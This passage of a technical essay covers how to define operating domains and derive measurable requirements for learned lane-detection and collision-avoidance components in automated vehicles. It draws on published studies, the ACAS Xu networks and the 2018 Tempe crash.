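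Their lists also need correction. The operating hours run from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., which includes many hours of darkness in a European winter, but the lighting condition allows only sunny to slightly cloudy. The component's ODD puts 95% of objects between 20 and 100 px², but in the data check almost 95% of the boxes are smaller than 100 × 100 pixels, or 10,000 px². Either the notation is imprecise or many of the objects could be far larger than the ODD allows.

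*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing list of thirty causes of degradation for a car's camera. It sorts them by whether they change the intensity of the pixels, their position, or both. It keeps obstructions, scratches, low light and distortion from a curved windscreen. It removes causes that only slow the camera down or make it drop images, because they do not change the content of an image. The lane tracker would still have to cope with the missing images, so its own ODD needs to include those causes. The original list also leaves out reflections that create ghost images, which a team concerned with wet roads would probably want to add. The paper is a proposal and uses expert input only as an illustration, so it offers no evidence that the resulting list is complete.

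### Building the list from partial operational domains

A developer cannot tell from a single list of conditions which requirements apply where. In their lane-centering study, Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore divide the operational design domain (ODD) into subsets called partial operational domains (PODs), and a team can attach particular requirements to each one.

The team first chooses the attributes that affect the model. This takes machine learning engineers, safety experts and domain specialists, since no one group is likely to know all the relevant effects. For example, the team includes road surface quality because it affects lane detection, but ambient temperature may not matter. The team keeps each rejected attribute in the ODD, tagged as excluded.

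The team then describes a starting point, POD0. For the lane detector, this might be a sunny day on dry asphalt with solid lines. The attributes form a tree in which, for example, "sun" is under "weather" and "weather" is under "environmental conditions". The team adds further PODs one at a time, and each must differ from every other in at least one attribute. POD1 might replace sun with rain and leave everything else unchanged.

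After each addition, the team merges the new POD with the earlier ones. In the published example, a POD with sun and a POD with rain combine into a domain whose weather is "sun or rain". The team keeps adding PODs until the merged domain covers everything in the ODD that is relevant to the model. It then checks that every attribute in the full ODD is either in the merged domain or among the tagged exclusions. If a new POD reveals an attribute that nobody had considered, the team adds it and revises the existing PODs. Each set of performance requirements applies to one or more named PODs, so the permitted error can differ between them.

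Merging PODs needs more care than the published example suggests, because the two PODs in that example differ only in the weather. Suppose POD0 is sun on a dry road and POD1 is rain on a wet road. A program that merges them attribute by attribute produces "sun or rain" on a "dry or wet" road. That includes sun on a wet road, where glare can be severe, although neither POD described it. A check that looks for each attribute value separately would still report full coverage. The team can avoid this by storing the merged domain as a list of combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full specification of PODs to future work, so they have not settled how to merge PODs in such cases.

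The tables of Werner and colleagues have the same problem. An "include" entry covers every combination with the other included values, and the format provides no way to make one attribute's range depend on another attribute. Werner and colleagues give the example of flight rules that restrict the permitted values of other parameters. A lane-detector team could not use such a table to allow rain by day and exclude it at night.

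### What shows that an attribute is irrelevant

The word "exclude" has opposite meanings in the two methods. Werner and colleagues exclude a condition when the system must not operate in it, whereas Shahbeigi and colleagues exclude an attribute when it has no effect on the model, so the component may operate at any value of it. A supplier who reads "temperature: excluded" in the wrong sense could switch the component off in harmless conditions or leave it running in dangerous ones. The safest remedy is to use separate labels, such as "outside the domain" and "no effect on the model".

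Under Werner and colleagues' rules, leaving out an attribute is also a claim that it has no effect, and the team must validate that claim. Their component table drops absolute altitude and geographical position without comment, so someone who has only the table cannot tell whether the engineers rejected these attributes or forgot them. The tags in the York method record that difference, and a short reason beside each tag would let reviewers check the decision.

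It can be unclear whether to exclude a condition such as temperature. The York lane-centering study lists it as a likely exclusion, but the camera study from the same group keeps "extreme temperature" as a cause of degradation. They can both be right, because ordinary temperatures may not affect the image, while extreme heat adds noise to the camera's sensor. The exclusion should therefore state a range, for example "no effect between −10 and 40 °C". In Kaakai and colleagues' takeoff example, even ordinary changes in temperature matter.

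A team can support its decision to exclude an attribute by tracing how that attribute could reach the model. Werner and colleagues recommend mapping the path of the sensor signal and everything that interacts with it. Radio reception, for instance, has no obvious route into a camera image. If an attribute does have a route, the team can run an experiment that changes it, holds the other conditions steady and compares the component's outputs. The framework by Shahbeigi and colleagues includes such tests or simulations for causes whose effect on the image is unknown.

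An experiment's result holds only for the conditions and the model version that the team tested. White and yellow paint, for example, may be easy to tell apart by day but look almost the same under orange street lamps. It therefore makes sense to keep recording excluded attributes with the test data. If the detector's errors later cluster at one value of an excluded attribute, the team can see that it was wrong to exclude that attribute.

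Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that people can choose the right attributes. Engineers describe a domain in terms of weather and road layout, whereas a model processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions that are hard for people, such as fog or rain, may differ from those that are hard for the model. They show a picture in which an object detector mistook street art for a bus, a case that no plausible list of driving conditions would include. They propose examining the trained model to find out where it works, then describing the gaps in terms that safety engineers can use.

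This is a good reason to revise the list after looking at the model's errors, but a first list is still needed. Ryan and McDermid would also design the model from a human description before examining it. Their position paper includes no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible the examination would be.

### How fine the division should be

Suppose the team extends lane centering beyond daylight. It lists four types of weather (clear, rain, fog and falling snow), three light levels (day, dusk and night), three road surfaces (dry, wet and snow-covered) and two types of marking (solid and dashed). The number of combinations is

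4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72.

If the team adds the state of the windscreen with five values (clean, wet, dirty, scratched and icy), the number rises to

72 × 5 = 360.

Leaving out that one attribute would eliminate 288 combinations, so a busy team has a strong incentive to accept weak evidence that the attribute is irrelevant.

Some combinations hardly ever occur. Rain rarely falls for long on a road that stays dry, so the team could remove the six combinations that contain both, leaving 66 of the original 72. Kaakai and colleagues rule out a stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet because no airport has a runway that high. But removing impossible cases may not reduce the total much. The camera study groups its causes of degradation into five sets, with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations. Judging by the states it lists for each cause, only the third set shrank, from 144 to 108. Shahbeigi and colleagues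 wisely keep the sets separate, because multiplying them would give more than 80 million combinations. They leave the choice of the most critical PODs to future work.

The team should split a condition when the correct output changes, as it does between falling snow and snow on the road. A split also makes sense when the system can tolerate different errors in each part. Belcaid and colleagues divide the surveillance area into three zones by distance and require a classification accuracy of at least 90% in two of them and 80% in the third.

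Performance is a less certain guide, because the team may not know in advance where it changes. If "rain" covers both drizzle and a downpour, good results in drizzle can hide failures in heavy rain. The camera study grades lens scratches as insignificant, tolerable for the model, or bad enough to impair detection. The team needs these distinctions, but it can set the boundaries between grades only after trying the model with scratched lenses.

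Very small divisions can leave too little data in each. If a team spreads 10,000 images over 360 combinations, each gets an average of about 28, and there may be none of fog over a snow-covered road at dusk. Every division also requires more testing. A practical approach is to begin with broad PODs and split one when the results within it vary widely. The York method allows this, since the team can add an attribute and revise the tree at any stage.

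Engineers can also derive the boundary from recorded data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) uses kernel functions, which measure how similar a new point is to points already in the data. The resulting domain can take any shape, so it can exclude combinations that never occur, and it is conservative where data are sparse. According to the paper, a fully truthful reconstruction of the ODD is not always possible. The method also uses only recorded variables, so it would not reveal that temperature matters if nobody had recorded it. Werner and colleagues advise teams to use existing data sets to find further attributes, not merely to generate the ODD, since the data may not represent the real surroundings.

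### How an automotive supplier defines its context

These methods assume that the people who write the ODD and the people who build the component work from the same information. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) studied whether this happens at a company that supplies sensor systems to car manufacturers. They held 13 interviews of about an hour each. Seven participants worked for suppliers, four for car manufacturers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. The researchers sorted the answers into themes, presented these to a focus group of four interviewees, and reported only the themes that a majority confirmed.

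The participants disagreed about where to begin. One described starting with a use case, exploring where it occurs and deriving the ODD from that. Another started with an ODD, selected use cases that fit it and adjusted both until they matched. All the participants accepted the definition of an ODD in the standard SAE J3016, but said that its format was not standardised. Manufacturers, and even teams within one manufacturer, used the term differently. Ten participants wanted the ODD to mention road and lane conditions explicitly, which suggests that the documents they knew did not always do so.

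Several of the confirmed problems would affect a lane-detector team. Participants could not tell what "good weather conditions" meant, so they had trouble comparing descriptions. They had no accepted way to argue that an ODD was complete. Teams did not record their assumptions about the surroundings as assumptions, so developers later could not tell them from facts. Some teams responded to the uncertainty by defining an overly narrow ODD and extending it in small steps, which made development and testing take a long time.

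Developers often had no part in defining the context. With "light rain", for example, the manufacturer may know where the car will drive, while the supplier's developers know what drops do to the camera's image. If the manufacturer just sends a finished list, nobody with both kinds of knowledge converts it into conditions for the component. The participants suggested involving developers earlier and agreeing on criteria for completeness.

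The interviews came mainly from one supplier and only four people checked the themes, so the study shows that these problems occur but not how common they are. Since then, ISO 34503, a 2023 standard, has given teams a common format, which Werner and colleagues adapted for their tables. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, still finds that specifying the ODD and linking it to the data get too little attention in safety standards. A shared table would make two suppliers' lists easier to compare, but it would not show either supplier what is missing.

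### A missing situation: the Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records that she was crossing outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB summary, the crash happened at 9:58 p.m., but the road was dry and lit by street lamps. A more detailed list of weather and road surfaces would therefore not have singled out this situation.

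Investigators found that the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The system then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which prevented it from predicting her path correctly (Streetsblog, 2019). It never classified her as a pedestrian. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely (KPBS, 2019). The investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

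The omitted situation combined a pedestrian with a place. A list can contain "pedestrians" under moving elements and "roads without crossings" under scenery, and its designers can still fail to consider the two together. Under Werner and colleagues' convention, including both values also includes their combination. The designers would then have committed themselves to handling a pedestrian away from a crossing, and a tester could have asked for evidence that the component did so.

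Other failures contributed to the crash. Bus & Motorcoach News reports that the board found an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity, and that Uber had not done enough about the risk of operators losing attention. The unstable classification was also a separate fault. A complete list of situations would have given the engineers a reason to test for it, but would not have corrected it.

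Ryan and McDermid cite the crash as an example of a model not understanding its domain, and argue that a more precise human description would at best close a few more gaps. The changing classifications partly support their view. But people cross roads away from crossings every day, and the designers could have added that to their list without knowing how the model worked internally. A team can look for similar gaps by taking each person or object in its ODD and asking where else it might appear. For lane centering, that would include a road crew with cones on a stretch of motorway that has no roadworks signs.

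## Choosing between one component and several

A team that has listed its operating situations can cover them with one component or several, even if the requirements differ between situations. For example, it can set a separate error limit for each partial operational domain and require a single lane detector to meet all the limits. The choice affects which functions need to be defined, how much data each model can learn from, and how easily engineers can trace a fault.

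Suppose lane centering must work by day and by night. The team could train one lane detector on both day and night images. It could train a day specialist and a night specialist, with a selector that routes each image to one of them. It could divide the work by subtask, with one model that finds painted lines and another that identifies which lines bound the car's lane. Or it could replace the detector, tracker and controller with one model that turns camera images into a planned path, which engineers call end-to-end driving.

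| Choice | Function statement | Training data | Interfaces | Fault diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component for all situations | One statement, with different error limits where needed | All images together | Image in, lane lines out | Engineers can see in which situations errors occur, but not why |
| One per situation, with a selector | One per specialist and one for the selector | A share of the images for each specialist, and situation labels for the selector | An extra one between selector and specialists | Engineers first check whether the selector chose correctly |
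| One per subtask | One for each step | Labels for each step's output | A defined meaning for every intermediate output | Engineers compare each step's output with what it should have been |
| One model from camera to path | One statement about how the car drives | Recorded driving | Only at the two ends | Engineers see a bad path and have to search for the cause |

A team that uses specialist components still has to define vague terms such as "night", and decide whether a lit tunnel at noon or a floodlit motorway at midnight counts. The selector that chooses among them is easiest to define when it can use information the system already has. If the selector is another trained model that classifies the image, it needs its own labels, requirements and tests.

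Dividing the work by subtask requires more definitions, but each is narrower. Suppose one model detects lane lines and a second chooses which to follow. If the car follows an old lane line through roadworks, engineers can check what the first model passed to the second. If it passed both the old and new lines, the second model chose wrongly. If it passed only the old ones, the first model failed, and the second could not have chosen the new lines.

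### How accurate the selector must be

Take a single component that misses 1.5% of objects, and two specialists that each miss 1% in their own situation and 30% in the other's. The figures are invented, but the calculation works for any others. If the selector sends a share *e* of the objects to the wrong specialist, the pair misses

(1 − e) × 1% + e × 30% = 1% + e × 29%.

With a selector error of 2%, that comes to 1.58%, so the pair is slightly worse than the single component. It is better only if

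1% + e × 29% < 1.5%, which means e < 0.5 / 29, or about 1.7%.

When the selector is wrong 2% of the time, the objects it sends to the wrong specialist account for 0.6 percentage points of the 1.58% miss rate, more than a third of all misses. The limit on selector error therefore depends heavily on how a specialist performs outside its own situation. If it missed 10% of objects there instead of 30%, the selector could be wrong 5.6% of the time. If it missed 60%, the limit would fall to about 0.85%.

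The formula assumes that a specialist's miss rate is the same whether or not the selector has made a mistake. In practice, the selector's mistakes would probably cluster in borderline conditions such as dusk. Both specialists may handle dusk about equally well, so a wrong choice adds few misses, or both may do badly, so even the right choice does not help much. The team can find out which by testing the selector and specialists together on borderline images.

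The formula also doesn't account for when the selector makes its mistakes. A 2% error rate amounts to 72 seconds in an hour of driving. The lane tracker can compensate for mistakes on single images scattered through the hour, but if they all occur in one long tunnel, the car uses an unsuitable detector for over a minute, even though the average miss rate may be the same.

The team could avoid the selector by running both specialists on every image and accepting any line that either detects. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1% × 30% = 0.3% of objects. But this design also accepts every false line from either specialist, and a false lane edge is more dangerous than a missed one.

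### Whether specialists learn better

The example is based on the assumption that a specialist does better in its own situation than a general model would. Delseny and colleagues describe three kinds of learning error that help show when this is true. Approximation error arises when even the best function the model can represent differs from the desired one. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs. Optimization error arises when the training algorithm fails to find the best function the data allow.

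A specialist has a simpler function to represent, so a model of a given size may have a lower approximation error. But it also has fewer training examples, which tends to raise the estimation error. If a team has 9,000 daytime images and 1,000 nighttime images, a specialist trained only on the nighttime images must learn everything from those 1,000. A single model can learn the shapes of bends and junctions from all 10,000, since those shapes are the same at night. This is a strong reason to keep one component, especially when the rare situations are also dangerous.

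The team can combine the two approaches by training a general model, then adjusting a copy for each situation. Each copy keeps some of what the general model learned, but the team still needs a selector and has to test every copy.

### Routers inside a model

Some models contain their own selector. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small learned network called the router sends each piece of input to one or a few of several subnetworks, called "experts". Normally nobody assigns an expert to a particular situation, such as day or night. Training adjusts the router and the experts together to reduce the whole model's error, so the input can end up divided among the experts in any way that helps. One expert might receive mostly patches of rough texture, whether they show asphalt, hedges or snow.

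The router may also send different parts of one image to different experts and blend the results. In that case no expert produces a complete set of lane lines, so an engineer cannot write a function statement for one expert that a tester could check against labelled lines. Retraining can also change how the work is divided among the experts. If engineers inspect the router and find that one expert handles mostly night images, they cannot assume the same will be true of the next version of the model.

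The team should therefore define and test such a model as one component. To make each expert a specialist with a definable function, the team would have to define the situations, label images by situation, train the router to follow those labels and test its choices. The router would then be an ordinary selector and would need the same kind of error limit.

### Collision avoidance with 45 networks

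Engineers tried splitting the task among many networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal part gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers had calculated a score for each advisory in 120 million combinations of these values and stored the scores in a table. Even after they thinned the table by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes.

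In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues replaced the table with one neural network. Its 600,000 parameters needed 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the space the table needed. The network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of the states, but in 1.5 million simulated encounters its estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was lower, at 1.27 per 10,000 compared with 1.55 for the table. Julian and colleagues think this may be because the network gives smoothly varying scores between the table's grid points. They caution that the encounters concentrated on near misses.

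The split came later, and the reason was speed. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The system may have to deal with 30 intruders and has one second between advisories. They first tried deleting connections from the network, but its errors had doubled by the time they had removed 60%, and the gain in speed would have been too small. They then trained a separate network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation:

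5 × 9 = 45.

Each network has about 11,000 parameters and takes the remaining five quantities as inputs. Only one has to run for each state, which made the system 3% faster than the table. The networks could no longer learn across previous advisories or times, but Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen found that performance did not suffer much. One likely reason is that the table gave each network about 2.7 million states to learn from. By contrast, a lane-detector team that divides its images by weather may have only a few hundred images in some groups.

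The 2016 work also contains an example of merging too much. Besides the neural network, Julian and colleagues tried to shrink the table by reusing similar parts of it. Their most compressed version used one basic policy regardless of the previous advisory. It gave unnecessary alerts, and the probability of an alert rose from about 55% to 63%. The probability of the system reversing the direction of its advice rose from 0.7% to 1.2%.

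The 2018 team moved one part of the function out of the networks. The table contained a penalty that kept the system from declaring "clear of conflict" during an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty caused an abrupt jump in the scores, which the networks reproduced badly. The team removed it from the training data and calculated it with a short formula after the network had run. The networks then fitted the rest of the table better. A lane-detector team can do the same with any part of the function it has a formula for, such as converting image positions to metres.

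### Which properties engineers could check

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used the 45 networks to test a program that searches for an input that violates a stated property. If the program proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every permitted input, including those never simulated. A proof is much stronger evidence than a good test score, but it can take very long. In the worst case, each additional unit in these networks doubles the work, and each network has 300 units. In practice, the program could rule out many cases without examining them one by one.

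| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Under the same conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties, for different relative movements) | 42 each | Held for all |
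| In a stated region, the network gives one particular advisory (four properties) | 1 each | Held |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The two properties were violated for different reasons. The network that violated the last property disagreed with the original table. This error had also appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 networks that violated the second property were behaving acceptably, according to Katz and colleagues, because they strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. In that case, the engineers had written the wrong property. A failed proof can reveal such a mistake, but if a network satisfies an unsuitable property,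 engineers may not notice.

The split helped because each search involved a small network. It wasn't needed to state the properties, since an engineer could have written the same ones for the single large network by fixing two of its inputs, the previous advisory and the time. Katz and colleagues did not try checking the large network, so their results do not show how much harder that would have been.

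The selector was also unusually reliable. The system issued the previous advisory itself, so that input is exact. It has to estimate the time to loss of vertical separation, but it can allow for uncertainty by evaluating several possible states and weighting their scores. Some of those states can use different networks, so the system doesn't have to rely on a single network.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its networks is correct. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, point out that most verification work checks properties of the networks on their own. But a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. In one sequence that Bak and Tran list, the system changes networks three times as the time to loss of vertical separation falls from 16 to 6 seconds. They found the compressed prototype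 unsafe when they examined the whole control loop. The networks are research prototypes, so the finding does not show that an operational system is unsafe. Still, a team that uses several specialist components must test the changeovers between them as well as each component.

### Why this does not carry over to camera images

The properties of the collision-avoidance networks are easy to write because the networks' inputs are physical quantities. For example, one property applies when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, within a stated range of angles and speeds. A lane detector's inputs are pixel values, and no set of limits on individual pixels picks out the images with worn paint or two sets of lines. Properties about the road therefore have the same grounding problem as partial specifications.

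The lookup table also scored every advisory in every listed state, so the engineers could tell when a network departed from the intended behaviour. A camera team lacks this advantage because its annotators can label only the images they have. Image models are also usually far larger than networks with 300 units, and a selector for lighting or weather has to infer the situation from sensors instead of reading it from the system's own records.

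Research on verification reflects this difference. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), ACAS Xu is still a benchmark, with 186 combinations of network and property. For perception networks, researchers more often check whether the output stays the same under small artificial changes to the image than under realistic ones. One benchmark in the competition addresses realistic changes by using a second network to generate variations of an image and checking that a handwritten-digit classifier labels them all correctly. The result covers only the variations that the second network can generate.

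The ACAS Xu approach could still be useful later in the lane-centering chain, where the controller receives a few numbers, such as the car's distance from the lane centre. If a team replaced the controller with a small trained network, it could try to prove that the network never steers left when the car is already too far left and heading further left. This is an argument for dividing the system by subtask, since only one component then takes images as input and the others keep inputs that engineers can reason about. The proof would assume that the detector and tracker deliver a correct distance.

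### One model from camera to path

An interface with a defined meaning can also lose information. Suppose the lane detector finds traces of a worn line, but its confidence falls just below the threshold, so it reports no line on that side. The tracker might have combined those traces with earlier images and placed the line correctly, but it never receives them. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this loss of information as a general weakness of modular systems. They add that developers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning. An end-to-end model can learn to use whatever helps it drive, including kerbs and the path of the car ahead.

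Part of the function statement may become simpler. The team no longer has to define a "visible" line, because it can require the car to stay within the lane that currently applies. In roadworks, a reviewer can check the car's path against the lane the road authority has marked.

But the function statement must now cover everything that influences the path. Guan and colleagues describe how early models that learned to imitate human drivers had difficulty at junctions, because the correct steering depends on whether the car should turn or go straight, and the view is the same in both cases. Researchers solved this by also giving the model a route command. Recorded driving also leaves part of the task undefined, because good drivers rarely drift far from their lane and so provide few examples of how to return to it. After an error, the model may be in a position it has hardly ever met in training,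 and further errors can follow. The function statement should therefore include recovery, and the team has to supply examples of it.

When intermediate outputs have no required meaning, the team loses several of the controls it had on the lane detector. A program can no longer check the spacing of reported lines, and no conflict flag warns of two sets of markings. The team cannot divide the permitted error between detection and steering, because the model has no boundary between them where either error could be measured. If the car heads for the barrier in roadworks, engineers can see the bad path but cannot tell directly whether the model followed an old line, misjudged the distance or reacted to something else.

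Many current systems are less extreme than this. As Guan and colleagues explain, "end-to-end" now often refers to systems that keep maps of the scene, detected objects or predicted movements, but train these parts together for the final driving task. UniAD, an influential example, performs detection, tracking, mapping and prediction in support of planning. Such outputs help engineers investigate errors, but they do not necessarily control the plan. A model could output correct lane lines and still base its path on other internal signals. A requirement on the lines constrains the car only if the planner gets all its information about the lane from them. Designing the planner that way restores the interface, and also the loss of information that the end-to-end design was supposed to avoid.

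*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design between one component and several. Each type of sensor gets its own encoder, a network that turns the sensor's data into a list of numbers. The model combines these lists into one shared representation, from which separate decoders produce outputs such as object positions or driving commands. If the camera fails, the laser scanner's encoder can still supply information. Kirchner and colleagues compare this with the redundant subsystems in ISO 26262, which must not share a common cause of failure.

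The proposal makes it possible to state a function for each decoder, but not for each encoder, because an encoder's output has no defined unit or meaning. The independence of the representations is also doubtful. In the implementation the paper outlines, the laser data become a depth image aligned with the camera's view, and one shared network processes the combined data. Misalignment between the sensors could therefore affect both sources. Kirchner and colleagues present no experiment and leave checking this independence to future work.

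### Dividing the safety argument instead

A team that cannot divide the model can still divide the car's safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. They apply part of the method to AV2.0, a system from the company Wayve in which a single neural network performs all the driving tasks. One of them works at Wayve.

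The argument builds on Assurance 2.0, a framework that adds defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, to the usual claims and evidence. The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument replaces this with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, supported by a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. It then divides by phase of development, with five stages for requirements, six for testing, and four for operation after release.

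For each stage, the team argues separately about people, tools, methods, working materials (such as data sets and documents) and the organisational environment. Each of these five factors also needs an argument that someone has measured its quality. That makes ten parts per stage and at least

15 × 10 = 150

parts in the full case. Chen and colleagues created spreadsheets to manage them and plan to generate the diagrams automatically.

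Chen and colleagues show three portions of the AV2.0 case. For the materials used to set requirements, the evidence includes documents that define the ODD and the intended behaviour, review reports, and a score for the data set. For the people who carry out the tests, it consists of CVs and reports on whether each person is suitably qualified. For the methods used after release, it consists of documented procedures and audits against standards. This evidence can reveal an untrained tester or a missing update procedure, and it does not depend on how the network works inside. But the published portions contain no results on how well AV2.0 drives, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly qualitative measures are not enough for complex evidence.

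The main difficulty is getting complete and correct requirements, which the argument depends on but the method leaves to a side claim. Dividing the argument by stage and factor does not tell the team which situations the requirements must cover. A team could have well-qualified testers, audited procedures and approved documents, and still have no requirement for a road with two sets of lines. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable arguments for newer driving models that also process language, but these arguments still need requirements that fit the particular car.

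An end-to-end model isn't divided into components, but a team can divide its claims about the model by operating situation. For roadworks, it could claim that the car stays in the temporary lane, or hands control back to the driver in time if it cannot. The evidence would be the car's paths in roadworks tests, and one defeater would be that all the tests used yellow temporary lines. The team doesn't need to know which internal part found the lines to make a claim about the car's path, so it can write such a claim for either a single network or a chain of components.

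## Deriving the component's requirements from the system's

The requirement "the car stays in its lane" does not specify how often the lane detector may miss a line, or how far a reported line may be from the real one. Those limits have to be derived from the limits on the car. *The missing link* observed in 2021 that safety requirements for automated driving applied to whole systems, while the proposed safety cases for learned components dealt with the components alone. It offered a template for an argument connecting the two. In their lane-centering study, Shahbeigi and colleagues have since derived numerical requirements for a component from those for the system, in steps an engineer can check.

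### From the car's limit to the detector's

The study assumes a car 1.8 m wide that drives at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) in a 3.7 m lane on a US highway. The car must stay within the safe drivable area under all conditions in the ODD, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

This gives perception, which includes the detector and the tracker, two requirements. First, its estimate of the car's sideways position may not be wrong by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive images, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, just under half of the car's total allowance. Second, the tracker may not carry lines forward from earlier images for more than 0.94 seconds. A later step treats 0.94 seconds as 94 images, which implies a camera that takes 100 images per second. The car travels about 29 m in 0.94 seconds, and about 44 m while the camera takes 143 images.

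A car in the middle of the lane has

(3.7 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.95 m

of free space on each side, so a position error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m for inaccurate steering and everything else. Shahbeigi and colleagues state that they derived the 0.66 m from the safe drivable area, but they do not show the calculation.

Four requirements for the detector then limit the position error of the lines, false detections, missed markings, and long runs of images without a line. A reported line must be at least 30 cm long, so that debris and scraps of paint do not count.

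Shahbeigi and colleagues consider three errors the most dangerous: reporting a line where there is none, reporting one closer to the car than the real line, and missing a line. They rank a false line further away than the real one as less critical. That makes sense if the detector also finds the real line and the tracker uses the nearer of the two. If the false line replaces the real one, the computed lane centre shifts towards the neighbouring lane, as in Sato and Chen's example of a missed left line. The ranking therefore depends on how the tracker chooses between lines, and this assumption should be included in the detector's requirements.

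### A sentence pattern for learned components

EARS templates have no place for an error rate or for the number of images over which to measure it, so Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a longer pattern. The right-hand column below gives an illustrative example of this pattern.

| Element | What the writer states | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD where the requirement applies | On a dry motorway in sunlight |
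| Condition | When it applies | when the markings of the car's lane are visible, |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | the sideways error of the reported lines |
| Relation | How the quantity compares with the limit | shall not exceed |
| Acceptance criterion | The limit | 0.66 m |
| Input number | The images over which the limit applies | for more than 143 consecutive images, |
| Probability of failure | How often the component may break the requirement | less than once in a stated number of hours, |
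| Confidence | How certain the team must be | with 95% confidence |

The input number is especially useful for a lane detector because it distinguishes a run of errors from the isolated misses that the tracker can bridge. The confidence element needs more work, because Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as the share of the time the condition must hold and as uncertainty about the requirement. A detector that meets its limit 90% of the time is different from one that the team is 90% sure will always meet it. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave this element to a later paper.

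### What accuracy, recall and precision measure

The requirements on the detector still have to become targets that a developer can measure on the model. Each image has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a correctly reported line and a false positive (FP) is a line that is not there. A false negative (FN) is a missed line. A true negative (TN) is an empty output when there is no line to report. Three metrics follow from the counts:

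accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Accuracy is the share of images that the model gets right. Recall is the share of real lines that it finds, and precision is the share of its reported lines that are real. The study requires accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995.

At these limits, the model may miss 90 of 1,000 real lines, but only 5 of 1,000 reported lines may be false. The stricter limit on false lines suits this system because the tracker can carry an old line forward after a miss but cannot easily recognise a false one. A fourth target limits the mean squared error of the correctly detected lines, which is the average squared distance between their reported and real positions.

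### Checking the arithmetic

The recall and precision targets come from two intermediate limits. The model may report no line in at most 79.8% of images and be wrong in at most 2.7%.

Shahbeigi and colleagues do not show how they reached 79.8%, but the number fits a simple calculation:

0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This is the probability of 94 empty images in a row if the images are independent, but consecutive road images are far from independent. At 100 images per second, the car moves only 31 cm between images, so one 29 m stretch of worn paint can produce all 94 empty images. The percentage of empty images does not show whether they are scattered or come in one long run, and the same is true of the percentage of mistakes made by a selector between specialist detectors.

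The limit of 79.8% also includes true negatives, where the detector correctly reports nothing because the road is unmarked. The tracker still has to manage without lines on these stretches, so the 94-image limit is partly a requirement on the road. The team has to exclude unmarked stretches longer than 29 m from the ODD or give the car another way to cross them.

For the 2.7% limit, Shahbeigi and colleagues try to allow for errors that persist. They assume that the failure probability *p* grows by 5% with each image in the run, and they require a total of no more than 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 143 images. Multiplying the probabilities reproduces their result:

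p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives p ≈ 0.027.

But a probability that starts at 0.027 and grows by 5% per image exceeds 1, the maximum possible, after about 75 images, and reaches about 28 by the last one. If the probability is capped at 1, the same calculation permits an error rate of about 24%. With no growth, it permits 86%. The mistake makes the limit stricter, but the result depends almost entirely on how strongly errors persist, and the paper gives no measurements to support the 5%.

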